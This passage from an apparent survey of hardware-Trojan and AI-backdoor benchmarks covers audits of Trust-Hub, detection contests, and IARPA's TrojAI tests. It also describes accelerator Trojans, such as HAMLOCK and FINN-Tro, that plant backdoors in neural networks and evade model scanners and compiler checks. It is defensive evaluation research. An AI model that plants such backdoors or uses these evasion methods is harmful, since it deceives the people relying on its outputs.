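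AES-T800 therefore fails on correctness, stealthiness and persistence, although its purpose is malicious. Slayback's earlier work supports part of this diagnosis. His schematic of AES-T500, which has the same trigger, also contains latches, even though he used a different synthesis tool. He also noticed that AES-T800 mixes key bits with a scrambling sequence and leaks the result at every clock cycle. The trigger only controls whether the sequence advances, so the leak is never dormant.

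### Triggers that never fire and hosts that don't work

Many other AES entries, and all four for the PIC16F84 microcontroller, also lose their malicious function in synthesis. Nobody has shown that most of the triggers in the entries Trust-Hub distributes as netlists can fire. Shakya and colleagues chose nets with very little activity as trigger locations. Krieg objects that this makes a Trojan hard for the attacker to control and doesn't guarantee that the trigger's inputs can ever take the required values together.

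Slayback failed to activate any of the 11 gate-level Trojans in the RS232 serial port, even with testbenches he wrote himself. He then tested whether Trojan triggers could be activated at all, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For almost every trigger he tried, the solver found no values that would activate it.

The documentation of those 11 entries still gives each Trojan an activation probability. Such an estimate can be positive even for an impossible trigger if it treats signals as independent. For example, if a trigger needs a signal and its inverse to both be 1, and each is 1 half the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 25%, even though the two can never be 1 together. Some of the 11 triggers may be possible, however, because Krieg doesn't separate cases where the solver proved no solution exists from cases where the search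 failed.

Normal testing could activate some triggers, because a few count only to 16 and others watch supposedly rare signals that switch several times in a short test. According to Slayback, the triggers in six AES entries count completed encryptions in a 128-bit counter and fire when it is full, which would take about 10²² years at a billion encryptions per second.

Krieg found that in ten RS232 entries written as source code, the Trojan works but the host serial port cannot send data. Some netlists also contain wiring errors, with both inputs of a trigger gate connected to the same signal.

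### How much depends on the assumed attacker

Several of Krieg's criteria are open to dispute. An extra port would not defeat an attack by a rogue engineer at the customer's own company, who could connect it. Mixed tabs and spaces, which he counts against AES-T800, can alert someone reading the source code but leave no trace in a netlist. He also denies that six AES entries are malicious, because their payload only flips the lowest bit of the ciphertext and he cannot see what an attacker would gain. But by his own definition, damage to integrity is enough, and decrypting an AES block with one wrong bit produces gibberish.

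However, few additional entries pass when these criteria are relaxed. Five of the 82 pass if stealthiness is ignored, and six pass if persistence is ignored as well. If only correctness is ignored, 33 pass. The headline result therefore depends mainly on correctness, which is less related to the drop-in scenario than the other criteria are.

Some correctness faults are more serious than others, though. Nine of the ten RS232 entries with a broken host have no other failing, and accepting them would raise the total from three to 12. Those nine are poorly suited to a test that runs the serial port, but a tool that only reads source code could still use them. The fault may also depend on which files or tools the auditor uses, because Slayback supplied testbenches that send bytes through a Trojan-free version he had assembled. The objection is more serious for another 20 entries that fail only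 on correctness, because a Trojan that cannot activate is no threat and these entries are netlists of the kind whose triggers Krieg mostly couldn't verify.

His test of persistence is more lenient. An entry passes if its malicious logic survives RTL synthesis, even though later steps might remove it. He explains only AES-T800 in full, covers the rest in short descriptions of common faults, and promises detailed reports as blog posts.

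Krieg concludes that most entries in the suite need debugging before they can be used in hardware experiments. He still values the suite as an educational resource for Trojan design, and presents his list of defects as a starting point for repairs.

### Easy to study, easy to spot

Unlike Krieg, Slayback wanted to make the entries usable by computer scientists with little background in electronics, and his opinion of the AES entries is almost the opposite of Krieg's. He recommends them to newcomers because most keep the trigger and payload in separate modules and all include a clean version. Krieg thinks the same modular structure makes the Trojans too easy to spot. Both judgements make sense, since a Trojan should be easy to find in a teaching example but not in a detector test. A collection for both groups would need to label each entry with its purpose.

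Slayback's thesis also records smaller errors that would slow a user down. The documentation gives the correct trigger for five of the ten RS232 source-code entries, the wrong trigger for two and an incomplete description for three. The code for these entries refers to a folder on the original author's computer, so it won't synthesise elsewhere without editing. AES-T1700 cannot leak the key correctly, because its payload needs the trigger to switch off again and the trigger never does.

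The RSA entries needed a one-character correction before Slayback could get a valid output in simulation. Krieg later judged one of them, basicRSA-T100, usable without changes. Someone may have corrected the file in the meantime, or the two auditors' tools may handle it differently. The gate-level RS232 entries show no such sign of repair. Slayback reported that he couldn't trigger them, and eight years later Krieg couldn't verify their behaviour.

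### Rare Trojan gates and repeated circuits

Even a collection of working Trojans can give misleading scores if the data is lopsided or repetitive. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) trained detectors to label individual gates in 30 Trust-Hub netlists. They mainly studied how detectors can explain an alarm to an engineer, but their data also shows two weaknesses in the usual way of testing.

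One weakness is class imbalance. The netlists contain 56,601 benign gates and 358 Trojan gates, a ratio of 158 to one. On the test set of 11,392 gates, a program that labels every gate benign would find no Trojans but still be 99.37% accurate. The team's main detector scored 99.33%, although it found 50 of the 72 Trojan gates and raised only 54 false alarms.

The other weakness is data leakage, which occurs when information from the test cases reaches the detector during training. In the main experiment, Whitten and colleagues pooled the gates from all 30 circuits and divided them at random. The detector therefore trained on some gates from a circuit and faced other gates from the same circuit in the test. The team also tried two stricter arrangements, holding out either one circuit at a time or a whole family of circuits with the same host:

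| Gates used for the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from all 30 circuits | 48% | 69% | 0.57 |
| One RS232 circuit at a time | 79% | 82% | 0.80 |
| One older benchmark circuit at a time | 4% | 6% | 0.06 |
| One whole family at a time | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.03 |

The high score for RS232 is less impressive than it looks. The 22 RS232 netlists consist of 11 infected designs, each in a 90 nm and a 180 nm version. When the team held out one version of a design, the other stayed in the training data, along with the remaining 20 RS232 netlists. When the team held out the whole RS232 family, the F1 score on it fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

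Whitten and colleagues interpret the 0.80 as evidence that the detector recognises genuine signs of a Trojan within one kind of circuit, but recognition of near-copies would explain it just as well. Removing the RS232 family also removes 239 of the 358 Trojan gates from which the detector could learn, so the fall to 0.05 doesn't measure leakage alone.

The choice of features is another cause, because the detector uses only five numbers per gate, such as its distance from the nearest output, and these depend heavily on the circuit's size and layout. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, a detector that uses 125 features of each gate's surroundings. Its developers reported that it correctly labelled 98.5% of Trojan gates and 98.1% of benign ones with whole families held out, so transfer to unfamiliar circuits seems possible. But with 158 benign gates for every Trojan gate, only about one alarm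 in four would be correct at those rates.

In his thesis, Slayback compared hashes of the source files and found direct evidence of duplication elsewhere in the suite. AES-T800, AES-T1100 and AES-T1400 contain the same trigger file, and AES-T1000 and AES-T1100 share a payload file. He found that the entries from AES-T800 to AES-T2100 copy their trigger, payload or both from earlier entries. Randomly splitting these entries into training and test sets would almost certainly put the same malicious code in both.

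Removing identical files would not solve the problem, because the trigger files in AES-T700 and AES-T1300 differ by a single space and so have different hashes. Whoever divides the data would have to compare the circuits themselves or keep all entries with the same host on one side of the split.

A detector can also learn to rely on the design habits of the people who made the collection. In *Grey Zone in Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojan Detection*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2018) observe that Trust-Hub's Trojans are all very unlikely to activate. They argue that this led to machine-learning detectors that search for signals that are almost always 0 or almost always 1. Testing on a held-out family of Trojans wouldn't reveal this reliance, because those Trojans also rarely activate.

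### Consequences for earlier detection results

Krieg lists the groups of entries on which four well-known detection methods were tested. FANCI, VeriTrust and VIPR were tested only on groups in which no entry passed his review, apart from one circuit he didn't assess. HaTCh was also tested on the RSA and interconnect groups, which have one passing entry each. The doubtful netlist triggers bear on the results of all four methods, but the faults in AES-T800 don't, because none of the methods was tested on the AES entries.

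The effect of a defective entry depends on the detection method. If a netlist's trigger can never fire, a formal verification tool may correctly report no harmful behaviour, but the result is scored as a miss. If synthesis leaves a trigger permanently on, a functional test may catch the payload easily and be credited with detecting a hard case. A side-channel test has nothing to measure if optimisation removed the Trojan before manufacture.

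Methods that analyse a circuit's structure without running it are less affected, because they can find the added gates whether or not the trigger works. A past success is therefore still evidence that the method can pick out those gates. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect a real attack, because an attacker needs a reachable trigger, which limits where the Trojan can go.

Neither audit reran any detectors, so their results don't show how much published scores would change if the entries were sound. Krieg suggests that some researchers may need to repeat their experiments on improved versions. The old entries remained in use after his paper appeared. The 30 netlists in the study by Whitten and colleagues come from 19 entries. Krieg had judged 18 of those entries ineffective and skipped the other.

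Some of the gate labels in that study are also doubtful. In the team's data, the 90 nm version of RS232-T1800 has no Trojan gates, but Slayback had found four added gates in that entry. He couldn't work out what they were meant to do beyond rapidly switching some internal wires.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) criticises Trust-Hub and other benchmarks because the location and size of every Trojan are public. Repairing the circuits and dividing them properly would not change that.

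## Contests scored on hidden designs

Contest organisers can keep the answers secret by releasing some designs for practice and scoring entries on others that entrants have not seen. How well this works depends on what stays secret, and contests differ in whether they hide the circuits, the Trojans or only the labels.

### Ten known Trojans in sixty hidden netlists

The CAD Contest at ICCAD is an annual competition at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design, and companies supply its problems. In 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence supplied Problem A, which required contestants to write programs that find hardware Trojans in gate-level netlists without a clean version for comparison.

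The organisers used ten types of Trojan, numbered T0 to T9. Eight came from Trust-Hub and two from industrial arithmetic circuits. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, describe the four groups and work out how many hidden netlists belong to each, which the organisers had not disclosed:

| Group | Types | Typical effect | Hidden netlists |
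|---|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | T0, T4 | Exposes secret data, such as an encryption key | 8 |
| Trigger events | T1, T2 | Changes a control signal, such as reset, after a rare input | 9 |
| Control flow manipulation | T5, T6 | Overwrites a few bits of a bus, such as a program counter | 8 |
| Selective logic modification | T3, T7, T8, T9 | Replaces a result with that of a different calculation | 15 |

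Entrants received the source code of all ten Trojans and 30 labelled netlists, two infected with each Trojan and ten clean. The organisers kept another 60 for the evaluation, 40 infected and 20 clean. The Trojans in these could have different constants or bus widths, and the synthesis settings could also differ. Each program had 30 minutes per netlist on a specified machine.

A correct verdict earned two points. On an infected netlist, the program also earned its F1 score for marking the Trojan's gates, which lies between 0 and 1. The maximum was therefore

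$$40 \times 3 + 20 \times 2 = 160$$

A program that always answers "infected" scores 40 × 2 = 80 points, half the maximum, before any credit for location, while one that always answers "clean" scores 40.

The scoring rule favours answering "infected" even on some netlists that are probably clean. Suppose a program estimates that a netlist is infected with probability $p$, and its expected F1 score on an infected netlist is 0.886, the average for the contest's top five teams. Answering "infected" scores $2.886\,p$ on average, and answering "clean" scores $2(1-p)$, so "infected" is the better answer whenever $p$ exceeds 0.41.

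The top five teams correctly classified only 70% of the clean netlists. At that rate, a buyer who checked 1,000 designs, of which 20 were infected, would get 294 false alarms. False alarms have little effect on the contest score because the clean netlists account for only 40 of the 160 points.

### Hand-written rules beat the contestants

After the contest, Nader Tehrani and colleagues built LoRD, a program that uses hand-written rules instead of machine learning. It treats a netlist as a graph of gates and searches for a structure typical of each type of Trojan. For T0, which leaks a key through a pseudo-random stream, it looks for a long chain of flip-flops with a feedback loop, then for outputs that mix the chain with other data. Nine rules cover the ten types, because T8 and T9 are similar enough to share one. If several rules match, LoRD uses the result of the one that marks the most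 gates.

LoRD identified all 40 infected netlists, with an average F1 score of 0.957, and correctly classified 19 of the 20 clean ones. This comes to about 156 points. The top five teams would have averaged about 143 even if they had identified every infected netlist. LoRD processed all 60 netlists in under a minute.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the contestants, because the LoRD team knew which hidden netlists were infected, though not which Trojan each one contained. However, the team chose its thresholds on the practice netlists and kept them fixed for the hidden ones.

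LoRD's rules come from the published source code of the ten Trojans. The hidden netlists therefore test whether a program can recognise a known Trojan after synthesis has rearranged its gates, but not whether it can find a new type. For every infected hidden netlist, two practice netlists contained the same type of Trojan. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) examines a similar overlap between sibling Trust-Hub circuits. Some of LoRD's rules also rely on wires in the same bus sharing a name, a clue that an attacker could remove by renaming the wires.

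The organisers had supplied labelled data to encourage machine learning, so the LoRD team also trained BERT, a small language model, on the practice netlists. Its F1 score for locating Trojan gates averaged just 0.254, even though the team ran each version only on netlists from the group it had been trained for. It found most of the Trojan gates but also flagged many harmless ones. The team blames this partly on having too few labelled designs. With ten known Trojans and 30 examples, studying the Trojans by hand worked better.

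Results from the beta stage, an earlier round of submissions, revealed which of the 60 netlists were infected, so an entrant could have written a final program that recognised those netlists and looked up the answers. The top teams' poor results on clean netlists suggest that they did not do this.

All the teams, and LoRD, flagged netlist 43, which is officially labelled clean. It may contain legitimate logic that resembles one of the ten Trojans, which would make it an especially useful test of false alarms. The label could also be wrong, and Krieg's and Slayback's audits of Trust-Hub are a reason to check it.

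### Attacking a hardened layout

The contests at the International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) in 2022 and 2023 tested prevention instead of detection. Entrants rearranged the chip layouts they were given to make later attacks harder. The threat in 2023 was a Trojan added after the design was finished, for instance by a dishonest fabrication plant. Such an attacker needs free space for extra gates and free routes for the wires that connect them.

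The 2023 contest used six cryptographic circuits designed with ASAP7, an open library of components for a 7 nm process. According to *Benchmarks* (2023), the New York University page that distributes the circuits, the organisers marked the flip-flops holding sensitive data, such as a secret key, as likely targets. Entries had to meet every timing limit and manufacturing rule, whereas the manufacturing rules had not been a hard constraint in 2022.

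The 2023 qualifying round measured security indirectly, by how much space and wiring capacity an attacker could exploit. These measures are quick to calculate, and entrants received the same scripts as the official scoring system, so they could check their progress. They could also optimise for the measures rather than for security. For example, a team might divide the free space into gaps too small to count, even though an attacker could merge them by moving a few gates.

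In the final round, the organisers tried to insert real Trojans into the hardened layouts. The circuits were the same as in the qualifying round, so only details of the Trojans remained hidden. NYU released examples of infected layouts but withheld the Trojans' netlists and some design reports. The layout files still contained names that identified the Trojans' parts, because the contest was about prevention and the organisers did not want to make the files harder to handle.

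*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider effort that grew out of the contest. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, defended the layouts against three experts, who kept developing new Trojans and ways to insert them. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

A successful insertion proves that a weakness exists, whereas the qualifying round's measures could only provide evidence of one. If an insertion fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a better attacker or a smaller Trojan might have succeeded. An active opponent is useful because the defence must withstand attacks that respond to it, as in TrojanGYM's test of a detector.

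### The framework released in 2025

Knechtel and colleagues published their evaluation framework in March 2025 under an open-source licence, and the journal's publisher gave it a badge for functional research materials. The framework contains the six layouts, the Trojans, the ASAP7 setup and the programs that check a layout, attempt the insertions and calculate scores. Separate downloads provide the circuits' source code, the contest's best results, the defence techniques and a reference procedure for producing layouts. NYU's *Post Contest* page links to the finalists' hardened layouts and infected versions of them.

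The framework has two modes. The "as in contest" mode reproduces the original scoring. The "extended" mode covers more attack and defence techniques but gives only separate measurements, because the team never adapted the overall score to it.

The framework's code is open, but running the evaluation requires two commercial Cadence tools. Knechtel and colleagues tested six versions of the main tool and found that results can vary between them. Versions older than the one used in the contest also lack a command for measuring wiring, so their scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. A paper that reports a score from the framework should therefore give the tool version as well as the layout.

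Researchers without licences can send hardened layouts to the organisers, who return scores and infected layouts. This is sensible for expensive tools, but the test is no longer hidden, because the framework includes the Trojans and designers of a new defence can study them in advance.

### Contests for attackers

Students at CSAW, a cybersecurity event with organisers at NYU, compete to make Trojans with generative AI. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025) used an AES encryption circuit as its target and offered easy, medium and hard tasks, with more points for harder ones. A team could submit all three. Software checked the basic function of each entry, and judges then checked that it followed the rules and awarded extra points, for example for the most creative use of AI. A monthly leaderboard ran until the October deadline. According to *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in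 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025), from RPI, where some of the entrants studied, teams could use only open-source circuits and design tools.

The task is harder in CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026). The target is an educational circuit board with a processor and an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured after manufacture. Teams must use the existing design's configuration file and basic documentation to work out how it operates, then add a Trojan and demonstrate an exploit. No person may write the hardware design for the Trojan or the exploit, although teams may use conventional software alongside the AI. The qualifying round ran from 18 September to 2 October, and finalists have 24 hours to complete a task on physical boards.

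These scores measure how well people and AI tools can make working Trojans. They reflect how hard the Trojans are to detect only if a task's rubric includes a detector. Points for creativity also make scores hard to compare between years. The entries could still be valuable test cases, particularly the 2026 ones, because a Trojan with an exploit demonstrated on a real board is known to work, while many Trust-Hub triggers may be unable to fire at all.

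The 2026 contest at the IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust (HOST) gives teams one week to create Trojans with generative AI and another to detect and repair those of other teams. Since the defenders face new Trojans, they can't prepare for them as ICCAD entrants could. However, a team's defensive result also depends on its opponents, so weak attackers would make every defence look strong.

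### TrojAI's sequestered tests

The most thoroughly documented hidden tests come from a programme on neural networks rather than circuits. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in trained models. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, while the hardware works normally. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models made for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from small malware detectors to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

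NIST ran the tests as a series of rounds. Most rounds had three sets of models:

- The training set was public, with labels, so that teams could develop detectors.
- NIST kept the test set on its own computers and used it for the official scores.
- NIST also withheld the holdout set, which it used to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

A round on image classifiers in February 2021, for example, had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. The test team later made the training sets much smaller, sometimes with only one clean model and one with a backdoor, to favour detectors that work with little data.

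Teams packaged their detectors in software containers, which NIST ran in virtual machines without network access, so the detectors could not send test models out or receive human help. Teams could find software errors on a separate server with a small set of public models, without using the hidden data. Official submissions had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models, so that it would remain usable after the round.

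In each dataset, the test team varied properties that might make a backdoor harder to find. Researchers can use this controlled variation to explain why a detector fails, which they can't do from a single leaderboard score. Later analysis found that many detectors coped well with changes in model architecture and source data but were very sensitive to trigger characteristics and to training settings such as the learning rate. A hardware suite could vary the host circuit, Trojan size and trigger type in the same way.

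### Fitting the test and fitting the score

Each score gives a team a little information about the hidden set. If a team changes its answer on only one model, it can work out that model's label from the change in score. TrojAI allowed a submission roughly every 12 hours, so recovering the labels of 288 models this way would take about 144 days. A team could also benefit from the scores without trying to recover labels, by keeping the submission variants that happened to score better.

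Reese and colleagues checked for this in the February 2021 round by comparing results on the three sets. Several teams' detectors did better on the training set than on the other two, a sign that they had partly memorised the public models. Results on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions do not seem to have distorted the ranking. The ICCAD contest, as Nader Tehrani and colleagues describe it, had no holdout set.

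Good results on the holdout set still apply only to models like those in the round. When the test team ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many did poorly. One team did well in the February 2021 round but badly on the models from both earlier rounds. Another team's detectors worked on more of the rounds as the programme went on, so wider generalisation was possible.

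Secrecy also doesn't stop teams from tuning to the scoring rule. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which compares a detector's stated probability with the truth. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a probability $p$ of having a backdoor receives the penalty

$$-\ln(1-p)$$

Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 if the detector gave that answer a probability of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and infinite for 1. Teams learned to avoid the largest penalties by clipping extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at distinguishing models.

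TrojAI then switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Clipping can't raise this figure, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a user who has to accept or reject a single model needs a threshold, and ROC-AUC doesn't provide or test one.

For methods that try to remove a backdoor, TrojAI used a measure called fidelity:

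$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy on normal inputs falls from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 (the share of ASR removed) × 0.9 (the share of accuracy kept) = 0.72. A method therefore can't score well by removing the backdoor if it also ruins the model. But a safe model with reduced accuracy can get the same score as an accurate one with a partly working backdoor, so both factors need to appear alongside the score.

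A hidden set also reflects its makers' decisions about what to include. In a round on language models in April 2024, TrojAI accepted a model with backdoors only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. The test team later tried these detectors on 12 models that it had left out because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, the median drop from such a change was less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time, so the excluded models were realistic threats.

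## Trojans demonstrated in AI accelerators

Public collections and contests include few AI accelerators with Trojans, so testers have to turn to research papers, where teams have built individual Trojans to show that an attack is possible. Each of these Trojans could serve as a test case if its makers documented it well enough for others to use.

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first hardware Trojan demonstrated in an AI accelerator. Their attacker works in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network built into its circuitry, and so knows the architecture and weights but has no training or test data. When the network processes a single image chosen as the trigger, the Trojan shifts the outputs of a few neurons in one layer so that the network predicts the attacker's class. Clements and Lao tested the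 attack on seven-layer convolutional networks using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On average, they had to alter only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer, and running the test images did not reveal the change.

This attacker has to know the model before the chip leaves the factory, but most accelerators run whatever model the customer supplies, which may not exist yet when the chip is made.

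### Weights replaced on their way into the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues avoided this problem with a Trojan that the attacker programs after the device is in use. They built it into Xilinx's deep learning processing unit, a commercial accelerator design for FPGAs, by altering the part that fetches data from memory. The attacker needs access to the design, and later to a device in the field to obtain its model and load the replacement weights. Warnecke and colleagues concede that this takes significant capabilities, but they think nation-states and multinational corporations have them.

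The team ran VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, on German traffic signs. With 30 weights replaced, the accelerator classified 78.15% of the images with a trigger patch as "right of way". The patch covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised model without the Trojan. The extra circuitry came to 0.24% of the accelerator and added no clock cycles.

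Quantisation made both versions of the backdoor less practical than floating-point tests alone would have suggested. In floating point, replacing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. On the accelerator, which uses 8-bit weights, the rate levelled off at 83%, even with up to 100 weights replaced. A sparser version needed only two changed weights in floating point, but those changes were so large that they widened the quantiser's range and altered 43,739 stored weights, far too many for a Trojan with little memory.

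The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage implies a total of about 43,700, roughly the size of the final layer. VGG-16 has millions of weights, so the 30 weights are a much smaller share of the whole model.

The Trojan replaces the weights whenever the target model runs, with or without the patch, so the logits may shift slightly on ordinary images even where the predicted class stays the same. A tester who doesn't know the trigger might notice this by comparing exact logits with those of a software copy. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator's outputs with the software model's, but they report no such test. They also point out that shuffling the order in which the weights arrive would stop the Trojan from finding its targets, although it would not reveal the Trojan.

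### A backdoor split between model and hardware

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the accelerator. The attacker alters one to three of the model's neurons so that a small patch in the image makes them unusually active, though the network still predicts the right class. On the infected accelerator, one small circuit monitors a few bits of those neurons' outputs. When the outputs cross a threshold, a second circuit raises the logit of the attacker's target class.

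The team tested three image classifiers on MNIST, the German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Without the infected hardware, the model assigned at most 0.6% of images with the patch to the attacker's class. With the infected hardware, the attack success rate was 100% for the versions that used one neuron and between 93% and 100% for the version that used three. The altered models lost up to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on normal images.

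A scanner that examines only the model will find little trace of this attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that pushes images into a wrong class, and no such patch exists until the model runs on the infected accelerator. A useful test case therefore has to include both the model and the infected circuit.

Amgain and colleagues ran six detectors on their attack. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on DFBA, an existing backdoor that sits entirely in the model:

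| Detectors | What they examined in HAMLOCK | Result on HAMLOCK | Result on DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, MNTD | Model alone | 0% detected | 0% detected |
| IBD-PSC, TED | Images and internal signals, model alone | ROC-AUC 0.47–0.51 | ROC-AUC 0.89–1.00 |
| STRIP, BBCaL | Inputs and outputs, with infected hardware | ROC-AUC 0.37–0.60 | ROC-AUC 0.40–0.63 |

Only IBD-PSC and TED did better on the ordinary backdoor than on HAMLOCK. Both look for images that activate a backdoor, but they were tested on HAMLOCK's images with a model in which those images do no harm, so a score near 0.5 (chance) was almost guaranteed. STRIP and BBCaL were tested on the complete system, which is closer to what a buyer would test. But they also missed the ordinary backdoor, so their failure on HAMLOCK is weak evidence that the split makes an attack harder to detect. In this experiment, only IBD-PSC and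 TED caught the ordinary backdoor almost every time, although Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that success for all the tools.

Retraining the model did little to stop the attack. The success rate stayed at 100% for the one-neuron versions and never fell below 89.5% for the three-neuron version.

The team did not run any hardware tests. They argued that logic (functional) testing would fail because a tester would be very unlikely to produce the internal state that activates the Trojan, and that side-channel analysis would fail because the Trojan's power draw would be hidden by normal differences between chips. These arguments are reasonable, but the team goes further in the abstract and calls the Trojan undetectable.

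The argument about logic testing is weaker if the tester has the model. The tester could use it to find image patches that drive a single neuron far above its usual range, then run images containing those patches on the chip. Amgain and colleagues did not try this, but they have published their code, so another team could.

### Slow damage, and a compiler that checks one image

*Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, by Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, presented six Trojans that gradually lower a model's accuracy by tampering with its parameters, whereas the Trojans described so far target particular images. The team, whose paper appeared at the electronic design conference ISQED 2026, found the most critical weights using partial derivatives, which measure how strongly a result responds to a small change in each weight. A defender could use the same analysis to decide which weights to protect first.

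The Trojans reduced the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, to as little as 15.2% on an FPGA accelerator. The largest drop was 83.6 percentage points. They added at most 136 lookup tables (the basic logic cells of an FPGA), or about 0.30%, and less than 0.025 W. Because the damage builds up over time, a single accuracy measurement on a new device could miss it.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacks FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a quantised network into an FPGA design with dedicated hardware for each layer. The attacker controls part of the compiler and does not need the user's model or the training data. The Trojan is in the last layer's hardware, where it counts inferences and changes the logits once the count reaches a set number.

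FINN can compare the generated design's output with a reference at several steps of the build. However, each check uses a single input and resets the design first, so a Trojan set to activate on the fifth inference stays inactive during the checks. The Trojan isn't in the model file either, because the compiler adds it later.

Ahmed and colleagues built six versions for each of two networks and ran them on a PYNQ-Z1 board. Half of the versions act on every fifth image, and the other half act on the fifth image and all later ones. Accuracy changed as follows:

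| Payload | MNIST, every fifth image | MNIST, from the fifth on | CIFAR-10, every fifth image | CIFAR-10, from the fifth on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean version) | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

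The 10.00% is simply what a classifier gets on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes if it always gives the same answer. The result for every fifth image follows from it. Four images in five keep the normal accuracy, and the fifth is right one time in ten:

$$\frac{4}{5} \times 84.19\% + \frac{1}{5} \times 10\% \approx 69.4\%$$

The measured figure is 69.80%, so the accuracy loss depends mostly on how often the Trojan acts, a rate the team set for the experiment.

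The severe versions have a delay of only five images, so they would fail any ordinary accuracy test on the finished board. Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a longer delay. At the CIFAR-10 accelerator's speed of 1,995 images per second, a 32-bit counter would take almost 25 days to fill, so a test case should let the tester vary the delay. The experiment convincingly shows a flaw in FINN's own checks, but it doesn't show that longer tests on the board would miss the Trojan.

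### A wrong key and early ageing

Some attacks leave no added circuit to find. Logic locking, or logic encryption, uses a secret key that is meant to stop a dishonest fabrication plant from making and selling working copies of a chip. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can make extra chips and activate them with a carefully chosen wrong key, which causes errors mainly on one class of input. In the largest accelerator they tested, running the ResNeXt29 model, accuracy fell by 74% on the chosen class and by 1.7% on average on other inputs.

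The compromised chip has the same gates and wires as a good one and differs only in its key. A detector that examines the netlist or layout can't tell them apart, even with a perfect clean copy for comparison. A test suite could include this case with little extra work, as one circuit with two keys.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest fabrication plant or supplier of circuit blocks alters the chip's design so that its multiply-accumulate units wear out faster. The chip is meant to pass the vendor's tests after manufacture and begin making errors later, in use. Evaluating a defence against this attack would require aged chips or a model of how they age.

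### The demonstrations side by side

| Demonstration | Host and altered part | Trigger and payload | Model and data | Measured effect | Overhead | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Chip with a built-in network; neurons in one layer | One chosen image; shifts neuron outputs | Seven-layer networks, MNIST | Chosen image gets the attacker's class | 0.03% of neurons in the layer | None found |
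| Xu and colleagues | Logic-locked accelerator; key | One class of input; wrong prediction | ResNeXt29 | Accuracy down 74% on that class, 1.7% on others | No added circuit | None found |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA; data loading | Target model plus image patch; replaces weights | VGG-16, traffic signs | 78.15% attack success | 0.24% of circuit | None found |
| Amgain and colleagues | Custom accelerators; neuron outputs and logits | Image patch; raises one logit | LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18; four datasets | 93–100% attack success | Up to 0.10% area, 3.39% power | Yes |
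| Grimsholm and colleagues | LeNet-5 accelerator on an FPGA; parameters | Gradual; alters parameters | LeNet-5 | Accuracy down to 15.2% | Up to 136 lookup tables (0.30%) | None found |
| Ahmed and colleagues | FINN accelerator on an FPGA; last layer | Inference count; changes logits | Two small networks; MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy down to 10.00% | Up to 6.71% more lookup tables | None found |

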